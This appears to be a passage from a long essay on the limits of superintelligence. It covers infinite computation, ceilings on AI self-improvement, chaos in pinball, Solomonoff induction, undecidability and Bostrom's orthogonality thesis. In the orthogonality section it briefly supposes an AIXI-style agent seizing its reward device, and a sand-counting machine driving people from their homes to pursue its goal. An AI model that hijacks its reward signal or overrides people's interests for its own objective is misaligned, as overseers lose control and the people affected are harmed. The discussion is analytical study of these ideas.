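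Confirmation that dark energy is weakening would make the fate of the universe less certain. That would remove one reason to reject Tipler's theory, but it would not be a reason to believe it. If space is flat and dark energy fades to nothing, expansion slows but continues forever. A collapse would require something more, such as dark energy that eventually starts to pull space together. Even then, the computers would still have to remove every event horizon.

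### Dyson's endless thought

Dyson's scheme relies on the cooling of a universe that expands forever. Such a universe offers unlimited time, but its supply of usable energy runs down. By Landauer's principle, however, a colder computer uses less energy to erase each bit. *Universe creation on a computer* expresses this with two integrals. The total energy spent is ∫ (dE/dt) dt, while the total information processed depends on ∫ (1/T)(dE/dt) dt. If the temperature *T* falls towards zero, the second integral can be infinite even when the first is finite.

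Suppose that a civilisation uses half of its energy while the universe cools to half its temperature. In the next period it uses half of what remains, but each erasure now takes half as much energy, so it can process the same amount of information as before. This can go on forever without exhausting the original supply. Each period would last longer than the one before, so thought would keep slowing but never stop. In Tipler's universe the temperature rises, so infinite processing requires infinite energy.

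Krauss and Starkman replied in 2000 that a finite system cannot perform infinitely many computations with finite energy and still support complex thought. *The Beginning and the End* considers two ways around this limit, long periods of hibernation and reversible computing, and finds the second highly promising because it avoids erasing information. Krauss and Starkman, however, argued that consciousness, or any sophisticated information processing, would have to erase something.

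Even if they are wrong about consciousness, a reversible computer with a fixed memory can produce only a finite number of different thoughts. With *N* bits, it has 2^N possible states. If it runs by fixed rules and nothing disturbs it, it must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat everything that followed. After that, it could run forever without learning anything new. To avoid repetition, it would need more and more memory, and therefore more matter or energy.

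Constant dark energy also rules out Dyson's scheme. In a universe with accelerating expansion, physicists expect the event horizon to give off faint radiation, which keeps the temperature above a tiny but fixed minimum. Each erasure then uses at least a fixed amount of energy, so a finite supply allows only finitely many erasures. The expansion also carries most of the universe's matter permanently out of reach, so a civilisation could not keep enlarging its memory.

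### Ceilings below the physical limits

An intelligence explosion could stop long before it reached the limits set by physics. Ord lists the limits it might reach, the highest of which is the limit of intelligence itself. Even a machine at that limit could lose a game whose rules favoured its opponent. Genewein and colleagues caution that AI far above the human level would not necessarily be able to cure ageing or reshape matter at will.

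The next limit on Ord's list is resources. Our solar system has one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars. Even if a civilisation spread outwards at a steady speed, the volume it reached would grow only with the cube of time, which is eventually slower than any exponential growth. Even if a galaxy-sized mind would be more intelligent than one powered by a single star, it would take a very long time to build.

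The remaining limits depend on how people and machines build AI. The best possible silicon chip may be far less powerful than the best possible computer, and the best possible neural network may make poor use of whatever computer it runs on. Training data can also run short. Much of what people know has never been put into words, and a system cannot easily learn a skill from text that does not describe it.

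Finally, the AI that starts the process may have a weakness that ends the process early. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, gives the example of a program that makes other programs faster and is then applied to its own code. The first round might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%. After a few more rounds, its method would find no further improvements, even though the hardware could still run a much better program.

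### How far software could improve

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden start from a future AI that can do all the work of AI research and estimate how much more efficiently AI could be trained before reaching a limit. They use "software" to mean everything that improves AI apart from more computing power, including algorithms and data.

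They first estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes roughly 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and they assume that training the first such AI would take 10²⁸. Matching human learning would therefore make training about 10,000 times more efficient. Because both figures are uncertain, they use a range from 100 to a million times.

Human learning is not the best possible either. Davidson and Houlden list ways in which an AI could improve on it.

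| Improvement on human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Far more data than a person meets in a lifetime | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Spending all the time on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better material to learn from | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining and extending the advantages of the ablest people | 3 to 10 times |
| A better basic learning method | 3 to 30 times |
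| Better communication between copies | 3 to 10 times |

The low estimates multiply to about 7,000 and the high ones to about 90 trillion. Davidson and Houlden cut the top of the range to 10 billion because some gains may overlap. After including the efficiency gap between AI training and human learning, they conclude that training could become between a million and 10¹⁶ times more efficient. That is 20 to 53 doublings, or 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent rate.

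They admit that the list involves a good deal of guesswork. The largest past gain in training efficiency they cite is a hundredfold improvement in three years, for the language model GPT-2. Most entries in the table are judgements about what seems plausible, and multiplying seven of them compounds their errors. The estimate is better evidence that there is a lot of room for improvement than that the amount falls within this particular range.

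The ceiling would also slow progress long before software reached it. In their central case, each doubling of research effort at first produces 1.2 doublings of software efficiency, and progress accelerates as long as this figure is above 1. They assume that it falls steadily to zero as software approaches the ceiling, so it drops below 1 after only a sixth of the doublings, and each later doubling takes longer than the one before. They still think it about 60% likely that such an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about 20% likely that it would compress more than ten.

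### Different ceilings and different minds

Yampolskiy expects self-improving systems to end up alike. He argues that if intelligence has a maximum, several systems will eventually reach it by different routes. They will then shorten their code to gain speed, until they all arrive at the smallest program with that level of ability, a practical variant of AIXI. He adds that the systems will not converge if intelligence has no upper limit, if several equally short programs share the maximum, or if the systems specialise in different environments.

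His argument also requires them to reach the maximum, and Ord's lower ceilings could stop them first. A system with plenty of chips but only text to learn from might prove theorems that no mathematician can follow, yet still be poor at judging whether a factory machine is about to fail. Another system, with few chips but detailed recordings of every kind of work to learn from, might judge the machine correctly but need weeks to prove a theorem that the first system proves in seconds.

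With more chips, the system trained on recordings would become much faster, but the text-trained system would still lack the experience it needs in the factory. We could therefore find out which ceiling has stopped a system by changing one input at a time. If extra chips bring no improvement but new data does, the system was short of data, and its weaknesses are probably in the subjects its training left out.

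## The pinball table and the limits of knowledge

A system that lacks data about factory machines cannot make up for it with more chips, and the same limit would apply to a mind with unlimited time to think. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence for which nothing would be uncertain and the future would be as plain as the past. This intelligence could analyse any amount of data, but it also knew every force and the position of every object at one instant. Endless self-improvement would provide only the ability to analyse the data.

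In *The Power of Intelligence*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) ask how much intelligence is worth without knowledge. Their post, which also appeared as "Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience", introduces a study of chaos by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. In a chaotic system, any uncertainty grows exponentially with time, so Heninger and Johnson argue that even a mind with arbitrarily large computing power could not predict such a system for long.

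### Twelve bounces

AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* analyzes a simplified game. Three disks, each with a radius *R* of 2 cm, stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless board, with gaps *L* of 5 cm between them. The ball bounces among the disks at constant speed, and the player tries to keep it there as long as possible.

Imagine two launches along parallel paths a tiny distance *d* apart.

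1. The two balls hit the first disk at slightly different points, where its surface faces in slightly different directions. The directions differ by an angle of at least d/R.
2. The bounce doubles this difference, so the paths leave the disk at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other.
3. Each ball then travels at least *L* before it reaches the next disk, by which time the paths are at least 2Ld/R apart.

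Since 2L/R is 5, every bounce multiplies the error by at least 5. The table starts from an error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the diameter of an atom.

| Bounces | Error in the ball's position |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 nanometres |
| 4 | 63 nanometres |
| 8 | 0.04 millimetres |
| 11 | 5 millimetres |
| 12 | 2.4 centimetres |

After 12 bounces the error is larger than a disk's radius, so one ball could hit a disk in the centre while the other missed it. More thought would not help, because the rules of motion are already known and simple. Better measurement would help only a little, since each extra bounce requires five times the precision. A launch a thousand times more precise would add about four bounces.

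AI Impacts also claims that quantum mechanics rules out anything better than atomic precision. This seems too strict for an object as heavy as a pinball. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle sets a minimum for the combined uncertainty in position and velocity, but the minimum shrinks as mass increases. For an 80-gram ball moving at one metre a second, the principle would allow a starting error of roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which grows to 2.4 cm after 22 bounces. So the quantum limit is probably nearer 22 bounces than 12, though heat and tiny flaws in the ball and disks would make any real limit lower.

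The weather is chaotic too. According to Heninger and Johnson, simulations forecast it fairly well for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on the local climate. That guess is still useful because the averages in many chaotic systems remain predictable when individual events do not. A superintelligence might find patterns in those averages that people have missed. In other chaotic systems, the averages also change unpredictably.

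### Steering what nobody can predict

Skilled players score well at pinball despite the chaos. According to AI Impacts, they catch the ball with the flippers and aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them, which keeps it out of the chaotic part of the board. AI Impacts still concludes that chaos limits how skilled a player can be. When *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* appeared on the forum LessWrong, several readers accepted the mathematics but rejected this conclusion. One quoted a claim that professionals can keep a ball in play for days, until they are too tired to continue.

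The critics mainly argue that control does not require long-range prediction. Suppose a camera locates the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre, and a magnet corrects its path before every bounce. The error grows to about half a millimetre by the next bounce, and the magnet brings it back to a tenth. The magnet can keep the ball among the disks indefinitely, although nobody could have predicted the ball's uncorrected path. Because the magnet's operator chose the route, the operator also knows roughly where the ball will be a thousand bounces from now.

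One reply in the LessWrong discussion adds that quick reactions, good predictions and strong interventions can substitute for one another. The plasma in a fusion reactor is so unstable that it would escape within milliseconds, but fairly simple control systems contain it by reacting fast. An agent that cared only about the score could also rebuild the pinball machine, for example by adding flippers, blocking the exit or reprogramming the counter.

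The substitution has limits, as attempts to control hurricanes show. The Transmitter's *Is the brain uncontrollable, like the weather* describes an early experiment that tried to disrupt a hurricane from within. The storm turned by 130 degrees and hit Georgia. Project Stormfury began in 1962 and ran for decades without success. In principle a tiny push can redirect a chaotic system, but only someone who can predict its effects knows which push to give. People who control plasma or a pinball don't need such foresight, because they can push hard and often. Nobody can do that to a hurricane yet. A superintelligence might, but only if it also had far more machinery.

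Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that Heninger and Johnson had treated two separate claims as one. He agrees that a superintelligence would not be omniscient, but thinks it could still be well above the human level. His example is an AI that does the work of 10 trillion unusually clever and conscientious people, each thinking at 100 times normal speed, with trillions of robot bodies. It could not forecast next month's weather in detail, but it would be far more capable than humanity.

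This reply seems right, because people face the same chaos. A rival gains nothing from its intelligence in tasks where nobody can do well, but it keeps its advantage in all the others. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* makes the same point about a conflict between AI and humanity. According to AI Impacts, chaos would matter more if people, perhaps with the help of specialised AI, were already close to the ceiling on many important skills, because a superintelligence would then have less of an advantage. The pinball calculation settles this for only one skill, and the others have to be checked individually.

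### Three frames of a falling apple

The pinball player at least knows the laws of motion. Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008) suggests that a powerful mind could discover such laws from very little data. On an imaginary Earth where people as gifted as Einstein are common, stars begin to change brightness, one every second. The changes encode a picture of about 4.2 million bits. After years of work, many scientists believe it shows objects in a space with five dimensions. Ten years after the first picture, a second shows that some of the objects have moved, and the third shows how their motion changes. The fifth looks almost exactly as the scientists expect.

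The pictures are video frames sent by slow, fairly unintelligent aliens who are running this Earth as a simulation. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in his observations. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

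Yudkowsky accepts a theoretical limit, which is that one new bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability. But he warns against assuming that a limit must be low just because it exists. Twenty well-chosen bits can pick out one of about a million equally likely hypotheses, and a single picture in the story has 4.2 million bits.

The computational physicist titotal, in *Could a superintelligence deduce*, replies that most of the bits in a video of an apple contain no information about gravity. Newton's theory holds that all masses attract one another, but the attraction between two apples falling side by side is too weak to see. If each weighs 100 grams and they are half a metre apart, the force between them is less than three trillionths of a newton, billions of times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze. In ten seconds it would move each apple by about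 a billionth of a metre. titotal's own figure is ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error, which doesn't affect the argument.

The video also fits other explanations. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might attract everything with a constant force. To prefer Newton's theory, the machine would have to suppose that an unseen object, some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in view, lies below the picture. Evidence for general relativity is even harder to find. Astronomers had to detect a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century, and then the bending of starlight near the Sun by about one two-thousandth of a degree. At the end of the post, titotal reveals that the post's pictures of an apple and some grass are computer graphics, made by programs that contain neither theory of gravity.

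A defender of Yudkowsky could answer that a program for general relativity might fit into a kilobyte, while a photograph can contain megabytes of data. But much of that data records the apple's colours. A hypothesis that explains the picture must also describe the camera, the planet and the apple, and describing them may take far more code than the laws of physics.

Yudkowsky's sentence may still be literally true. A mind that knows enough mathematics can write down the equations of general relativity and list them as a possibility before it sees any apple. To judge them probable, it needs an observation that would turn out differently if they were false. Three frames in which the rival theories predict the same pixels can't provide one, however much the mind thinks about them. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between metal balls in 1798 with apparatus built for the purpose. A superintelligence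 might think of his experiment within seconds, but someone would still have to perform it.

### What the induction bound promises

In *That Alien Message*, the standard for using evidence perfectly is *Solomonoff induction*, the method by which AIXI weighs its hypotheses and makes predictions. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the method's total error is limited. For a world that produces a sequence of zeros and ones, Hutter (2000), in *Error Bounds for Universal Solomonoff Sequence Prediction*, states the limit as

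Σ E[(ξ_t − μ_t)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ), summed over every step *t*,

apart from a constant that depends on the reference machine. Here μ_t is the true probability that the next bit is a 1, given the bits so far, and ξ_t is the probability that Solomonoff induction gives it. *E* stands for the average over all the sequences the world might produce, and K(μ) is the world's complexity in bits. For a complexity of 1,000 bits, the limit is about 347.

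The proof is short.

1. The true hypothesis starts with a weight of about 2^(−K(μ)). The probability that Solomonoff induction gives to any sequence is therefore at least that fraction of the sequence's true probability.
2. So the logarithm of the true probability divided by the predicted one can never exceed K(μ) × ln 2, however long the sequence.
3. This logarithm is a sum with one term for each step. On average, a step at which the two probabilities of a 1 differ by *d* adds at least 2d² to it.
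4. The expected sum of 2d² is therefore at most K(μ) × ln 2, and the expected sum of d² is at most half of that.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a limit twice as large because it counts the errors for 0 and for 1 separately.

This guarantee is remarkable because the total error stays finite even over an infinite sequence. Each prediction that is wrong by at least 0.1 adds at least 0.01 to the total, so with a limit of 347, the expected number of such errors is at most about 34,700, even in a sequence of a trillion bits. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls this bound the key result that justifies the method for long sequences of low complexity. The bound supports Yudkowsky's view that, in principle, a simple world can be learned from few mistakes.

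But the bound compares predictions with true probabilities, which may leave the outcome uncertain. For a sequence of fair coin tosses, Solomonoff induction soon assigns each side a probability of 50%. Its error then approaches zero, but it still cannot predict the next toss.

The bound also can't be used to predict when the errors will come. A world could follow one simple rule for a trillion bits and then switch to another. Specifying when the switch happens takes only about 40 bits, so the limit on the total error hardly changes. Yet a predictor that had been almost perfect for a trillion bits could be badly wrong about the next one, with no warning.

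Solomonoff induction also cannot learn facts that never affect its observations. If Newton's and Einstein's theories predict the same webcam video, it can predict every pixel correctly without learning which theory is true. A low total error therefore means it predicts the video well, but the video may be a very small part of the world. No one can compute the complexity of our world, but if it were a billion bits, the limit on total error would be about 347 million.

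Finally, the guarantee applies to exact Solomonoff induction, which no computer can perform. People commonly defend the method by saying that the choice of reference machine matters less as data accumulate, and that computers can approximate the method. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) argues that these two defences conflict, because computable approximations do not always converge on the same predictions.

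*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that even an excellent approximation can lose the guarantee. Its average performance over all worlds can be arbitrarily close to the ideal, while its total squared error in some worlds grows exponentially with their complexity. The proof alters the ideal predictions only after sequences to which Solomonoff induction assigns extremely low probability, so average performance barely drops. But some world produces exactly those sequences, and in that world the altered predictor is wrong at every changed step. A real machine may well do better than this worst case, but the figure of 347 is not guaranteed to hold for it.

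### Halting, Gödel and Wolpert

Even a mind with unlimited time and every observation it wanted would be unable to answer some questions. The best known is the *halting problem*, which is to determine whether a given program will stop or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly for every program and input.

Suppose such a program existed. A programmer could use it to write a second program, D, which takes the code of any program and checks whether that program would stop when given its own code. D then runs forever if the answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "runs forever". When D receives its own code, either answer about D is wrong.

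This rules out a single method that works for all programs, but people can still settle many individual cases. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, finished settling whether each Turing machine (a very simple model of a computer) with two symbols and five states stops when started on a blank tape. There are almost 17 trillion such machines, and the longest-running one that stops does so after 47,176,870 steps. Engineers can also avoid the problem by writing programs in a form that guarantees they will stop.

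Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules of proof that a program can check. In the slightly stronger version that J. Barkley Rosser published in 1936, if such a system is consistent and includes basic arithmetic, it can neither prove nor disprove some statement about whole numbers. Mathematicians can add that statement as a new axiom, but the theorem also applies to the enlarged system, which leaves another statement undecided. No program can therefore list a consistent set of axioms that settles every question about whole numbers. The theorem doesn't limit how many questions a mind can settle, and it doesn't bear on most questions in medicine or engineering.

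The physicist David Wolpert proved a similar result about prediction in *Physical Limits of Inference* (2008). If two devices each answer yes or no, and any setting of one can occur with any setting of the other, then at least one of them is unable to predict the other's answers without error.

For example, suppose device A must answer "Will B answer yes?" and device B must answer "Will A answer no?". A is right only if the two answers match, and B is right only if they differ, so they cannot both be right. At most one of the devices can therefore predict the other infallibly. This result does not depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or a lack of computing power, so it also applies to Laplace's clockwork universe.

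A contributor to Edge notes a related problem with predicting oneself. Simulating one's own thinking takes longer than simply thinking, so the prediction arrives too late.

Wolpert's theorem does not prevent anyone from predicting an eclipse, because the Moon does not react to forecasts. Even predictors that react to one another can be right most of the time, or give probabilities instead of definite answers. The reflective oracles described earlier avoid the contradiction by answering at random in such cases. But the theorem does mean that the nearly perfect agents in Hutter's society cannot all be omniscient about one another.

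### Hard problems and slow experiments

Some questions have answers that a computer could find only with an impractical amount of work. Suppose a planner must make a series of yes-or-no choices and has no better method than trying every combination. Each extra choice doubles the work. A supercomputer that checks 10¹⁸ combinations a second could try every combination of about 84 choices in a year. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, running at its physical limit, could do the same for about 193. Its speed is about 109 doublings greater, but that allows only 109 more choices.

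Cleverer methods often avoid this search. Genewein and colleagues include computational complexity among the limits on superintelligence, but note that the known limits often describe the worst case and that approximate solutions can work well in practice. A delivery company, for instance, can use a good route without proving that it is the shortest.

Nobody has proved that all the problems usually considered hard are hard. Computer scientists still don't know whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, a question known as P versus NP. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that one standard problem of this kind takes exponential time in the worst case. If one of these refutations is correct, some searches are easier than most experts assumed. Some other problems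 are known to be hard. For example, perfect play in a version of chess on boards of any size provably takes exponential time.

Experiments raise a different difficulty, because a faster computer does not speed up the physical world. Genewein and colleagues point out that experiments on anything too complex to simulate precisely, such as an organism or an economy, have to run in real time. If a drug causes harm only after ten years, a trial that detects the harm directly takes ten years. A good enough simulation could replace the trial, but building one requires detailed measurements of the body, which also take time. In the LessWrong discussion of pinball, one participant observed that people can design an mRNA vaccine in two days but may need a year or more to test, manufacture and approve it.

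More intelligence could still save a lot of time. Twenty ideal yes-or-no experiments are enough to distinguish a million hypotheses. If each takes a year, an experimenter who can plan all twenty in advance can run them at the same time and finish within a year. A less skilled experimenter might need hundreds and run them one after another. But even perfectly chosen experiments take at least as long as the longest one needed.

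### Knowledge that grows without end

None of these limits stops knowledge from growing. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that there is no upper limit to what people can come to know and achieve, apart from what the laws of nature forbid. Every solution raises new problems, which can be solved in turn. Knowledge can therefore grow without bound, but at any given time it is finite, contains errors, and is small compared with what remains to be learned.

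Even if the endless growth of knowledge that Deutsch describes could somehow be completed, it would not produce omniscience. The sequence 2, 4, 6, ... goes on forever and never includes an odd number. Similarly, a mind could learn new theorems forever and never find out what Cleopatra ate on her tenth birthday, if no trace of the meal survives. Endless growth would also need endless memory, which a universe with constant dark energy would not provide.

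Deutsch also denies that AI could understand things that are beyond people in principle. In his view, people can already grasp any explanation given enough time and memory, so a machine could surpass them only in speed and memory. But those advantages could still put some explanations beyond people in practice. If a machine took an hour to find an explanation that a person would need ten thousand years to read, no human could live long enough to understand it.

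Genewein and colleagues, most of them researchers at Google DeepMind, conclude that superintelligence "is neither omniscient nor omnipotent". Besides complexity and real time, the limits they list include the laws of physics, logic, imperfect measurement and the difficulty of rearranging matter. They still think it unlikely that AI would level off near human intelligence. They also warn that it is hard to tell from these limits whether a particular feat is possible, such as simulating a whole human brain or restoring the climate. For example, no theorem about programs or pinballs rules out a cure for ageing, but nobody knows how many measurements and years of trials it would take to find one.

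## Bostrom's sand-counting machine and the effect of knowledge on goals

Even if a cure for ageing is possible, a superintelligence would look for one only if doing so served its goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) imagines an AI whose sole fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on the small Philippine island of Boracay. Suppose this machine knew as much as any mind can. It would know how tides move the sand and which counting methods produce the fewest errors. It would also know that people find the project pointless, and it could explain their reasons better than they can.

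Most of this knowledge would change only the machine's instrumental goals. For example, if it learned that a storm was about to wash away a beach, it would count the sand there first.

Some discoveries could disturb the machine's final goal, because a goal can rest on a mistake. A person might devote a lifetime to serving a god who does not exist. The machine's goal assumes a boundary between sand and gravel, which geologists commonly draw at two millimetres for convenience. Once the machine learned that nature has no such boundary, it would have to decide what counts as a grain of sand, but no answer would make it kind. Knowledge could make the machine good only if moral knowledge affected final goals in a way that knowledge of storms and gravel does not.

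### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom denies that intelligence has this effect. His *orthogonality thesis* is that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. Orthogonal axes on a graph meet at right angles, and a point's position on one doesn't determine its position on the other. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end.

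His main reason is that a search for the best plan works the same way whatever the plan is for. If a programmer reverses the scoring in a chess program, it will search for ways to lose as thoroughly as it searched for ways to win.

Bostrom also warns against imagining a human in the machine's place. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their brains are nearly identical, and their minds are very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. A person who counted sand for a year would get bored and start to wonder what the point was. Boredom is a motive that evolved in animals, and a machine can plan well without it.

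Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, admits that the thesis is false taken literally. A machine that wants to be much less intelligent will not stay intelligent for long. A machine also cannot function as an intelligent agent if its goal takes five planets' worth of material to write down, or if it needs twenty years each time it checks what its goal is. After excluding such cases, he defends the narrower claim that "high-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals". The goal of counting sand is not excluded, because it is easy to describe and does not mention intelligence.

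Armstrong's argument starts with AIXI, an agent that maximises whatever reward it receives. Anyone who can measure progress towards a goal can use the measurement as a reward, so in theory there could be an AIXI for every measurable goal. AIXI cannot exist in our world, so Armstrong imagines giving it the task of designing a machine that can exist and has the same goal. If it would succeed, a highly intelligent machine with that goal is possible.

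AIXI supports a slightly different conclusion from the one he wants. It pursues reward, so it would count sand only as long as counting was the best way to get reward. If it could take control of the device that sends the reward, it might stop counting sand. Armstrong sets such problems of measurement aside. These problems show that it is hard to make a machine care about sand itself, but they give no reason to think that a machine that didn't care about sand would care about people.

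He also lists what someone who denies the thesis has to accept. A human society would have to fail to build an efficient machine that pursues some particular goal, even with a million years, enormous resources and every incentive. For the incentive, he imagines a powerful and truthful being that promises to reward the society if it succeeds, destroy it if it fails, and never run the finished program. The society would also have to be unable to achieve the goal itself, however much it wanted to. This seems absurd for counting sand, because people who had to count the grains on Boracay to save their lives would become very good at it.

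### Possible minds and likely minds

The thesis is about which minds are possible. Bostrom notes that it does not imply engineers could easily give a superintelligence any goal they chose. Someone could accept the thesis and still expect that almost all the superintelligences people build will be kind, or that almost none will.

Which goals a machine is likely to have depends on how people build it. A particular team will build the first advanced systems, using particular methods and aiming at a small range of goals. For that reason, Armstrong thinks the thesis matters to designers mainly as a warning that high intelligence will not give a machine good goals if they fail to. Bostrom thought it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with humanlike values. He wrote this before language models, which learn from human writing, so his estimate may not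 hold for them.

The claim that a mind without limits would have to be good is much stronger than a claim about likely designs, so it needs an argument that also covers the sand-counting machine.

### Moral truths as motives

The best argument of this kind runs as follows.

1. Some moral claims are true, whatever anyone wants or believes.
2. A mind without limits on its intelligence would come to know these truths.
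3. Anyone who sincerely judges that an act is wrong has some motivation not to do it.
4. In a mind without limits, this motivation would outweigh all others.
5. So a mind without limits would act morally, whatever final goal it started with.

The first premise is moral realism and the third is motivational internalism. Informal versions of the argument often leave out the fourth, but the conclusion does not follow without it. For example, someone may sincerely believe they ought to give more to charity, feel some pull to do so, and still keep the money.

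The argument does not depend on omniscience, which the previous section found to be unattainable, because the machine could learn every important moral truth without being able to predict a game of pinball.

Those who reject moral realism deny the first premise. They think the sand-counter could learn what every human society has thought about right and wrong, but there would be no further moral facts to discover. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) treats moral realism as a serious possibility and compares moral truths to mathematical ones. Humans, aliens and AI systems can all prove the same theorems, so perhaps they could reach the same moral conclusions. Even then, she sees only "a decent chance" that AI and humans would agree about values, because nobody has established what the moral truths are or how to discover them.

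Moral realism alone would not change the machine's behaviour. Suppose it is objectively wrong to drive the people of Boracay from their homes so that the machine can count the sand underneath. The machine learns this in the same way that it learns the height of the island's highest hill. It can now predict more accurately who will protest, but it still ranks its plans by how many grains they allow it to count. The discovery would change that ranking only if the third premise were also true.

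The philosopher David Hume denied that belief alone can move anyone to act. On his theory an agent also needs a desire, and the sand-counter has no desire to be moral. Hume's theory would be enough to save the orthogonality thesis, but Bostrom does not want to rely on it, so he describes several ways the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong.

- The machine might have a standing desire strong enough to override any motivation that comes with its moral beliefs. This denies the fourth premise.
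- High intelligence might not lead to the beliefs that motivate. A machine could be excellent at planning and lack some faculty that is necessary for fully understanding moral facts. This denies the second premise.
- The machine might have nothing that works like a human belief or desire. A theory about how human beliefs motivate people would then not apply to it.

Bostrom illustrates the difference between intelligence and reason with a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit. This man cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. But the man could be brilliant at scheduling all his operations for Tuesdays, and the thesis uses "intelligence" to mean only this kind of skill at achieving goals.

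Chalmers presents this as a dispute between Hume and Immanuel Kant, who held that reason itself requires moral conduct. If Hume was right, values are independent of intelligence, and designers have to supply them. If Kant was right, designers will have less control over a superintelligent machine's values, but those values will be better the more rational the machine is. A Kantian could accept everything in the previous paragraph, because Kant's claim is about rational agents and Parfit's man is not fully rational. The practical question for a Kantian is whether repeated self-improvement would produce reason in Kant's sense or only better planning. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion relies on machines that design machines well, which takes only planning and technical skill.

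### Two senses of intelligence

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that people who warn about superintelligence use "intelligence" in two different senses when they claim that AI will become superintelligent and that a superintelligence could have any goal. In the first claim, intelligence seems to mean the general ability that put humans ahead of other animals, which includes the ability to question one's own goals. In the second, it means only the ability to achieve given goals. If both claims use the general sense, the second looks false, since a superintelligence would see that its goal was foolish. The second claim may be true if both use the narrow sense, but then nothing shows that a machine with only that ability would surpass humanity.

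Dung argues in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* that an opponent of the orthogonality thesis has to show that moral reasoning and knowledge constrain a system's final goals. The ability to question goals does not show this by itself. A doctor who wonders whether to give up medicine compares it with other things she cares about, such as her family or her health. The sand-counter cares only about counting sand. It can ask whether its goal is reasonable by human standards, conclude that it is not, and use this conclusion only to predict what humans will do.

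Even a sand-counter that is intelligent only in the narrow sense can question every instrumental goal it has. It can abandon a theory or a method of counting, or decide to spend ten years studying physics first. Müller and Cannon would have to name a task that a machine must perform to surpass people and that it can perform only if it is able to give up its final goal. Engineering research and running a company do not seem to be such tasks.

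An online post, *The Superwisdom Thesis*, tries to link intelligence to goals by definition. It claims that intelligence includes the capacity to tell better from worse. Any good planner has this capacity, but needs a standard of what is better. For a chess program, the better of two moves is the one more likely to win. The sand-counter would have excellent judgement about plans for counting sand.

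The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has a similar but more tentative doubt. In Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, he says he has always defined intelligence as achieving complex goals in complex environments. By this definition, a system that rearranged every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse could be highly intelligent. Yet the goal strikes him as stupid, somehow "out of harmony with the Cosmos", and he would like an account of intelligence that explains why. He says this is an intuition and that he does not have all the answers.

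Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran an institute for AI safety, replies that the goal is stupid by the standard of Goertzel's own goals, but that "stupid" in this sense doesn't mean lacking intelligence as either of them had defined it. He seems right about the definitions, but his reply leaves open Goertzel's underlying hope that some goals are worse than others in a way that any sufficiently great mind would notice and care about. That hope amounts to the second and third premises of the convergence argument, and an intuition about Mickey Mouse doesn't support them, because it is a human intuition.

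### Machines that learn their goals

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, gives a more specific reason for optimism. Goals that are friendly to humans seem too abstract to program in advance with confidence, so a superintelligence might have to learn them. Petersen argues that a superintelligence that has to learn complex final goals must in effect reason about what its goals are. It would also see especially clearly that no sharp line separates one agent's goals from another's. Its reasoning about its own goals might then take other agents' goals into account, as ethical reasoning does.

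This argument does not apply to the sand-counter, whose goal is simple enough to program directly. It also depends on what the machine treats as evidence about its goals. A machine designed to find out what its makers want would have to study people, and might come to give their wishes some weight. A machine designed to find out which number its makers have written in a sealed envelope would also study people, but only to guess the number. The second machine could accept, like the first, that there is no sharp line between agents and still have no reason to help anyone. So Petersen's argument is best read as a claim about which designs are likely to turn out well.

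Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, goes further and claims that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models. In living things, knowledge and values evolved together. An animal notices what might feed it or kill it and ignores most of the rest. Language models learn to continue texts written by people, and so absorb human values along with human knowledge. If someone asks such a model to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, the design will not involve using human flesh, because almost nothing in the model's training makes that a plausible continuation.

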